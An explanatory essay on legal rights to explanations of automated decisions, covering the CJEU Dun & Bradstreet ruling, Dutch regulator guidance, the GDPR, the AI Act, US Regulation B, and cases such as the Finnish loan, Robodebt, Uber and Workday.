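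The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful to what the system did. An account that does not match fails the test, however well it would justify the refusal. In CK's case, the CJEU said that if the agency had in fact used another profile, it had to explain how it had reached that result and why the result differed from the one it had shown her.

The lender's letter, which cited income and a missed payment but omitted the postcode, would be hard to defend. If the postcode decided the case, the letter misdescribes the procedure. If it contributed only 2 points out of 50, the lender could argue that a concise explanation may omit it, though the applicant is supposed to learn which of her data the lender used. A counterfactual explanation that mentioned only the missed payment would also leave out the postcode.

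The weak point is that applicants may be unable to check an explanation themselves. The Viennese judges had asked whether CK must receive enough information to establish for herself that the explanation was true, and the CJEU's answer did not go that far. She has a right to see her own data and correct them, but she may need a regulator or a court to find out whether the agency described its procedure honestly. CK was lucky that the two results contradicted each other, because an applicant who receives a plausible but false letter has no such clue.

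The duty to explain also does not require the agency to justify its decision. If the agency had marked CK down for living in a certain district and told her so clearly, it would have met the duty. Other rules determine whether it may use the district at all.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance, because the answer depends on the case. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, has to give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. According to the GDPR's preamble, the result should not be a refusal to tell the applicant anything.

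This arrangement is sensible because other borrowers' scores might be the best evidence of whether the agency told CK the truth, and a judge can examine them without showing them to her. But it only works if she takes the dispute to court, which is a lot to expect over a contract worth 10 euros a month.

### The Dutch regulator's draft

The ruling leaves a lender with a practical question about what to write. The Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft answer on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the two explanations it would require:

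- The *general explanation* describes the process for everyone. It lists the categories of data that the system may use and how much the factors count overall. The organisation gives it without being asked, usually before it decides, for instance on the application form.
- The *specific explanation* is for the person who asks. It covers the data that counted in her case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate steps such as a score, and how all this led to the decision.

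An organisation normally has a month to supply the specific explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a trade press report, describes a Finnish case that the regulator uses to show what such an explanation can reveal. After a lender automatically refused a man a loan, he asked why and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

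The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them. Short lists of rules and small formulas are the easiest. The regulator's example is a formula that predicts the price of a house in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre, so anyone can see how size affects the price. Larger models that an organisation can make clearer with techniques such as attribution methods or counterfactuals fall in the middle. The regulator warns that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so the organisation may have to add other information.

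Opaque models, including large neural networks, are at the far end, and the regulator thinks no adequate technique exists for explaining them. Before using one, organisations must work out whether they will be able to explain its decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models for such decisions are unlikely to meet their duty. Rudin reached much the same position on technical grounds.

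The draft also rules out asking a language model to explain itself. Suppose a model is asked for the square root of 9 and answers 3, adding that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to accept the answer, but it doesn't show how the system produced it. The regulator argues that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training, and cites a paper concluding that language models can't explain themselves. That conclusion is stronger than the experiments support, since self-explanations do contain some real information. Still, a lender that sent out its chatbot's explanation without testing it could not claim to have described the procedure actually applied.

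The draft also calls for clear language. Its bad example is a letter telling the applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and its better one names the loan amount as the factor with the most effect. Following a Dutch court, the draft tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly". That advice suits a points table, because the lender knows how the score was reached. If the lender only roughly understands its model, leaving out "possibly" would make the letter clearer but less honest.

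The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In the announcement for *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a workshop at the CPDP data protection conference that month, the regulator promised to publish the guidance later in the year. For now the text is a draft, and even a final version would be one regulator's reading of the law, which courts could reject.

### Proposals to change Article 22

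In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The new wording would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would give lenders a firmer basis for automating refusals.

The governments of the member states, which decide on such laws together with the European Parliament, seem to have been unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22 from the governments' first compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the Parliament start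 once its members have their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the decisions that the GDPR misses. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person also took part. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness. If the decision seriously affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In a credit case, she would ask the lender rather than the firm that built the model.

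The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not extend to systems that run critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant whom the lender refused automatically would therefore use the GDPR. If her file instead went to a loan officer with a score attached, she would use Article 86, and the officer's involvement would no longer prevent her from getting an explanation.

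It is uncertain when the applicant can start relying on Article 86. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, moving the duties in the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's note, points out that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose original date was 2 August 2026, so on a plain reading she can already rely on it.

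The rule that makes a credit-scoring system "high-risk" is in the first section of Chapter III. If that rule does not yet apply, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. But Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list exists, so the duty to explain could apply anyway. The second reading seems more natural, but under it the lender would have to explain a system before the duties to document it and keep records of it had taken effect.

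### Principal reasons in American law

The American rule is much older and was written with points tables in mind. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

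The official commentary on the regulation similarly requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to mention it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

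The commentary also describes two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for everyone who applied. The factors on which she did worst by comparison are her principal reasons. Take the case in which her income added 20 points to her score, the missed payment 15 and her postcode 15, and suppose the averages are as follows:

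| Factor | Her points | Average of those who only just qualified | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Missed payment | 15 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Postcode | 15 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 29 | | 23 | |

If the lender names two reasons, the first method gives the missed payment and her income, and the second gives the missed payment and her postcode. In this example, most people who only just qualified also came from poorly scored areas, so the first method gives her postcode almost no weight. The commentary accepts both methods. Shapley values depend on the choice of comparison in the same way.

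A complex model may have no points to compare. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and has been more lenient since. But circulars only interpret the law, and the regulation itself requires specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models.

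### Colorado and the United Kingdom

Regulation B gives applicants reasons but no right to contest the decision. Colorado tried to add one in its AI Act of 2024, which covered important decisions about matters such as lending, jobs and housing. As passed, the act required an organisation that decided against someone to state the principal reasons, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and what data it had used and where they came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses objected to the burden, and the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. In 2026 it took up the subject again in a new bill, SB 26-189.

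The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make automated decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted between March and May 2026 on draft guidance about the new rules. British judges may take the ruling on Dun & Bradstreet into account but don't have to follow it.

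### What the applicant would receive

Suppose the lender's system automatically refuses the applicant because her low income and the missed payment give her a score of 50, above the limit of 30. For the AI Act, suppose instead that a loan officer who could see the score made the decision.

| | What the lender must tell her | Whether she can get a person to look at it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | That it used her income and the missed payment, how they took her to 50, and perhaps what would have brought her under 30 | Yes, if the lender relies on a contract or her consent |
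| AI Act, Article 86 | What part the score played in the officer's decision, and the main elements of that decision | Not under this article |
| Regulation B | That its principal reasons were her income and the missed payment | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | The same reasons, what the model contributed, and which data it used from which sources | Yes, on appeal, where technically feasible |
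| UK law since 2025 | That it made an automated decision about her and, if she asks, the logic involved | Yes |

All five require some explanation, and the GDPR and Regulation B most clearly require a faithful one. None requires the lender to persuade her that one missed payment is a good enough reason to refuse a loan. Regulation B is nearly explicit about this, since it lets the lender cite the age of her car without explaining why that counts against her.

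Other parts of the law do require justification, but usually to a regulator or court rather than to the applicant. Under the GDPR, a lender that relies on the contract exception must be able to show that automating the decision was necessary for the contract, which would justify using the machine but not refusing her. It must also be able to show the regulator that it handles data lawfully and fairly. If its refusals fall more heavily on one group, discrimination law may require it to defend the factors it uses, but only if someone brings a case.

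The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a right to justification, because a reviewer who hears an applicant's argument would ordinarily have to reply. The article does not specify what the reply must contain. If a refused applicant argued that her bank had caused a missed payment, the reviewer could read her argument and confirm the refusal without giving a reason, and she would still have received the human intervention the article requires.

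The Dutch regulator seems to want more than that. In October 2026 it reported on 29 debt-collection agencies, some of which used AI to search registers and social media and estimate how likely people were to pay. It found that some of their decisions were fully automated in breach of the law. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), Katja Mur, a board member at the regulator, called for an employee "of flesh and blood" who can answer for the decision. The agencies' trade association agreed that people should assess decisions with serious consequences, but said it could not yet tell whether the findings were typical of its members.

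## Whether explanations help people contest decisions and get redress

The EU's highest court wants people to receive explanations so that they can contest automated decisions. But a clear, courteous explanation may also persuade them that there is nothing to contest. Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the court's Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes this more likely.

### Explanations that calm people down

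Metikoš, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, points out that the company writes the explanation itself. The court said that a formula doesn't explain a decision to a layperson, so the company chooses what to say instead, and it would rather avoid blame. Without the technical material, the person affected can't ask an independent expert to check the explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or judge has to review the explanation first, and because these bodies are overloaded, the company gains time. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't entitle people to an accurate one.

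This overstates the law, since a false letter doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", but it describes more accurately what an applicant can enforce. Metikoš doesn't want to abolish the right, and hopes judges will interpret Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring models that people can read and giving outside critics more access.

There is some evidence that explanations make people trust an unfavourable decision more and feel less inclined to appeal it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the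 process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

The two kinds of explanation lowered people's intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.80 points for a description of how the AI works and 0.93 for an account of the recommendation itself. A litigant can't learn from the general description whether the AI made a mistake in her case, so most of the fall probably didn't come from people learning that their own ruling was sound. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, takes this as a reason for courts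 to explain themselves. Metikoš could cite the same figure as evidence that explanations sedate people.

Which of them is right depends on whether the people who gave up had a good case. UCD Smurfit School describes the ruling only as unfavourable, and not as right or wrong, so its figures can't settle the matter. In an invented example, a court rules against 100 people and gets 20 of the rulings wrong. Without explanations, half of the losers appeal, whether or not they have a good case. Explanations then reduce the number of appeals to 35, which could happen in two ways:

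| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings that nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Explanations that help people spot mistakes | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| Explanations that only reassure people | 28 | 7 | 13 |

A court that counted only its appeals would see the same improvement in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a mistake that a good explanation would reveal, and see whether those participants became more willing to appeal.

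According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection regulator tells organisations in draft guidance that explaining decisions can spare them unnecessary objections. That is a benefit if the objections would have failed anyway, but an organisation that writes its own explanations has a motive to make every objection look hopeless. Some theories of fair procedure give another reason not to welcome a fall in appeals. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that letting people contest decisions can be valuable because it respects their dignity, apart from any errors it corrects. On that view, someone who loses an appeal against a correct ruling has still been shown respect that the court owed her.

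### The loan that a Swedish speaker would have got

In the Finnish loan case that the Dutch regulator cites, an explanation provoked people rather than calming them. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a sparsely populated area and was trying to buy building materials online.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by a group that investigates automated decisions, describes a man who asked a company for the reasons behind its decision about him. The company first replied that it didn't have to justify the decision. It then told him that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, that such a rating could differ a good deal from the actual person, and that this might seem unfair. After both replies, he still didn't know what had counted against him.

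A man who was refused a loan complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, who investigated for more than a year. He had no record of missed payments, so the scoring system had used his age, sex, first language and where he lived. The company had never asked what he earned. The system gave each group points based on how many of its members had a bad credit history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

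In AlgorithmWatch's longer version, the man's own request for an explanation achieved almost nothing, and he learned the truth because an official with the power to investigate took up his complaint. PPC Land's summary of the Dutch draft makes it sound as though he learned the truth by requesting an explanation.

The ombudsman then brought the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which made the company justify what it had done. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, go through its reasoning factor by factor. The tribunal accepted that lenders may assess whether people can repay. But it held that this means looking at a person's own income, assets and credit history, and that a lender may not rely solely on how other people with the same characteristics behave. It then took the factors one at a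 time:

- **Sex** could not count, because EU law forbids using it as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- **First language** would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, and the company had no compelling argument for doing that.
- **Place of residence** failed for lack of evidence. The company had not shown that figures about an area reveal whether one person living there can repay.
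- **Age** might be acceptable in assessing the creditworthiness of young people, but the company had not used it in that way.

In March 2018 the tribunal banned the method and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that no outside body should be able to define a lender's criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did.

The tribunal did need part of the model explained. It had to know which facts about the man went into his score and whether each one raised or lowered it. This was easy to establish for a points system once somebody had the power to ask. The explanation led to a remedy because the tribunal could then demand a justification for each factor and ban the method when the company had none. A letter giving the man the same information in 2015 would have saved time by showing him that he had a case, but he would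 still have needed the tribunal.

The remedy also covered only one company and came more than two and a half years after he wanted the building materials. According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said that other lenders used similar scoring, as far as her office knew. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, later reminded banks that they are responsible for their credit decisions even when they buy the scores. Svea Ekonomi, meanwhile, was still not explaining its decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that another Finnish official found the company's automatic processing applied an upper age limit and ignored applicants' finances. He ordered the company to tell the person who had complained how its system worked.

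### Simple rules that did harm for years

The Finnish scoring method stayed in use until someone could see it. Anyone with a calculator could find the flaw in the averaging rule in Australia's Robodebt system, but the rule stayed in use for years.

People who received a debt notice could ask the welfare agency to review it and then go to a tribunal, and some who did so won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. Rulings at that level were private, so other claimants had no way of knowing about them, and the agency went on averaging. The tribunal understood the method and could set aside the debt in the case before it, but it could not stop the agency from sending more notices.

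That took a case in a higher court, brought by Victoria Legal Aid for a woman named Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no lawful basis. The next year it promised to refund more than 700 million Australian dollars to hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission, an official inquiry with power to compel witnesses, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. These bodies could judge the averaging without a better explanation of it, by comparing it with the law on benefits, which requires the agency to establish what a person actually earned.

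The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved both an easily understood rule and an opaque risk model. For years the Dutch tax authority treated parents who had made small mistakes, such as underpaying their share of childcare costs, as entitled to nothing. It demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The model helped select applications for officials to examine, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who received a high-risk file could not see what had produced the score.

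Parents repeatedly asked for reasons. Some who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text. Many took the authority to court, and the courts had the power to overturn its decisions. But the country's highest administrative court read the law as requiring full repayment, and kept to that reading until October 2019. By then lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had been pressing the government for some time. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised judges and parliament as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month.

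An honest explanation of the risk model would have done some good here by showing that nationality counted against people, which the Dutch data protection regulator found discriminatory in 2020. But it would not have helped a parent whom the authority had picked out for a legitimate reason and then ruined over a small mistake. Her complaint was about the repayment rule, which officials could state in a sentence. The judges who were supposed to check that rule agreed with the officials.

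### Holding companies to account without opening the model

Other people have got a hearing, and sometimes money, while knowing next to nothing about how the software worked.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint was partly about software that cut drivers off from the platform. The Dutch regulator investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently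 removed some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions.

Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says its policies include human review. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

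The regulator's case depends on whether a human being took part in each decision and how badly the decision affected the driver, not on how the software recognised fraud. But if the system flagged a driver for suspected detours to raise the fare, he needs to know which trips it flagged so that he can clear his name, for example by showing that a road was closed. The fine gives him neither that information nor pay for the days he couldn't work. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

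The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) required even less explanation. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

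To decide the case, the tribunal had to know what the chatbot had written, what the policy was, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He had kept a screenshot. Nobody had to find out why the chatbot got the policy wrong, just as a court doesn't ask why a ticket clerk misremembered a fare. The airline's defence, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, would be awkward for a philosopher who thinks that machines can owe justifications. Companies might welcome that view as a way to avoid liability, and a customer who had to seek redress from the chatbot would have got nothing.

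Contesting a decision is much harder when the person affected has no screenshot, as the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. No one told him that software had screened him out. According to HR Dive, he inferred it because the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night. He sued in February 2023, claiming that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and other applicants have since joined him.

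On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims against Workday to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California's civil rights law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin also let one applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software screens people out using signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a late claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. Lin decided only whether the claims could proceed, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

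The claims need different kinds of evidence. To show that the software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, Mobley's lawyers need the results for a large number of applicants, but they don't need to examine the model. To show that it penalises gaps left by medical leave, they will probably need to find out how it treats those gaps, either by examining the model or by running altered applications through it. This second claim depends on an explanation much more than the Uber or Air Canada cases did.

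So far, the lawyers have had trouble getting even the results. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the court refused a request for data on which groups the applicants in Workday's bias evaluation belonged to, because Workday said that no such data existed. A further order, of 29 May 2026, concerned the bias tests that Workday says it carries out. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge found that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand, although some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

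The court did order Workday to produce official records on the make-up of its own staff, because it uses the same tools to hire them. But the order on testing creates an unfortunate incentive. The three authors, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put their bias testing under the direction of counsel to keep it privileged. A company that follows this advice can tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say it discriminated against them.

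### The person who signs

Workday's defence depends on employers' staff really making the decisions. European law also relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes, so it matters whether they do.

Montgomery cites a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, which found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated output and to check it less carefully than their own judgement. Herbert, the personnel manager, would be right to defer to a system that had usually proved right when they disagreed, but deferring makes him a poor safeguard. If he reads the score before the application, he may see mainly what supports the score. PPC Land reports that organisations replying to a Dutch consultation in 2025 named this tendency to defer as a persistent difficulty in arranging human review.

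The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when a system largely outside their control goes wrong. The person protects the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A loan officer who has ninety seconds for each file and a target for approving the model's recommendations is in this position. If the refusals turn out to be discriminatory, the lender can blame her because she signed them.

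Montgomery argues that institutions use two opposite stories to distance themselves from decisions. Air Canada said that its chatbot had acted by itself, and Workday says that people decide. The stories do have that purpose in common, but Workday's could be true in a way that Air Canada's could not. Employers' records could show whether recruiters really decide, for example through how often they interview people whom the software ranked low and how long they have a file open before rejecting it. If an audit found that a model got one refusal in 50 wrong, but loan officers overturned only one refusal in 1,000, their review would be catching at most a twentieth of the mistakes, even if they sincerely believed they were weighing each case.

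The officers could use the same figures to defend themselves, by showing that the lender gave them a task nobody could do. An officer's review counts only if she has time to read the file, some evidence besides the score, and permission to disagree without having to defend herself each time. An explanation of the score would help her review if she has these things, but otherwise it just lets her fill in the box marked "reason" more quickly.

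### Why so few people complain

People are unlikely to ask for human review of an automated decision if they don't know they can. In April 2025 the research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 Dutch adults for the country's data protection regulator. PPC Land reports that 37 per cent did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, although 89 per cent knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data. The same share, 37 per cent, perhaps including some of the same people, believed in a right that Invior had made up, the right not to be treated by a computer.

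People often don't suspect that a decision was automated. When the survey described someone whom several large companies had turned down for a job, only 39 per cent of respondents thought it likely that an algorithm was involved. The figure was 36 per cent for a man on a housing list who was never invited to a viewing. The housing example was a real case. The man, called Jason, eventually requested his data and discovered that software had been excluding him because it miscalculated his income. The right of access helped him find the error, but only because he thought to use it.

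Invior also asked people whether an organisation had ever decided against them without being able to tell them why, with or without a computer involved. Nineteen per cent said yes. Of those, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the regulator, and 39 per cent did nothing. Among the people who did nothing, 31 per cent didn't know they could complain, 27 per cent didn't know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point.

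In a group of 100 Dutch adults, about 19 have had such a decision. Eight of them complained to the organisation, one went to the regulator and seven did nothing. Only 15 per cent of the people Invior invited completed the survey, and they belonged to a panel of people who like answering surveys, so the real number who do nothing may be higher. Participants in the Dublin experiment were keenest to appeal when they had no explanation, but they only had to mark a point on a scale, and the Dutch figures show that many people who actually receive an unexplained decision never complain.

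Between a bad decision and a remedy, a person has to get through four stages. She needs *notice* that somebody made a decision about her and that software played a part. She needs *access* to enough information to show what was wrong. She needs a *forum* that will hear her, at a cost she can bear. And the forum needs the *power* to change the result and be willing to use it. Moffatt had all four, which is why a dispute over a few hundred dollars succeeded. In the other cases at least one was missing:

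| Case | What was missing | What made up for it |
|---|---|---|
| The Finnish loan | Access, because the lender kept back the factors it had scored | An ombudsman who could investigate |
| Robodebt | Power, because each tribunal ruling dealt with a single debt | A test case in a higher court |
| Childcare benefits | Access to the files, and judges willing to question the repayment rule | Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament |
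| Uber | Notice, and a forum that one driver could easily use alone | An association that complained for all of them |
| Workday | Notice, and most of the data on results | A lawsuit, so far only in part |

An explanation of the model provides some of the access a person needs and, if it is given without a request, some of the notice. It doesn't help with the other two requirements, and because a person needs all four, improving one has a limited effect. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, and half of those who reach each stage get through it. About six obtain a remedy. If perfect explanations got everyone through the access stage, that number would double to about 12, leaving about 88 without a remedy.

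Explanations could also reduce the number of people who contest decisions, if they reassured people who would otherwise have looked for a way to appeal. A lender that wanted to avoid this could end its refusal letter with the name of an employee who can reverse the decision, the evidence that employee would accept (such as a bank's statement that a transfer failed), and the regulator's address in case the employee says no. It could also publish how many refusals the employee reverses.
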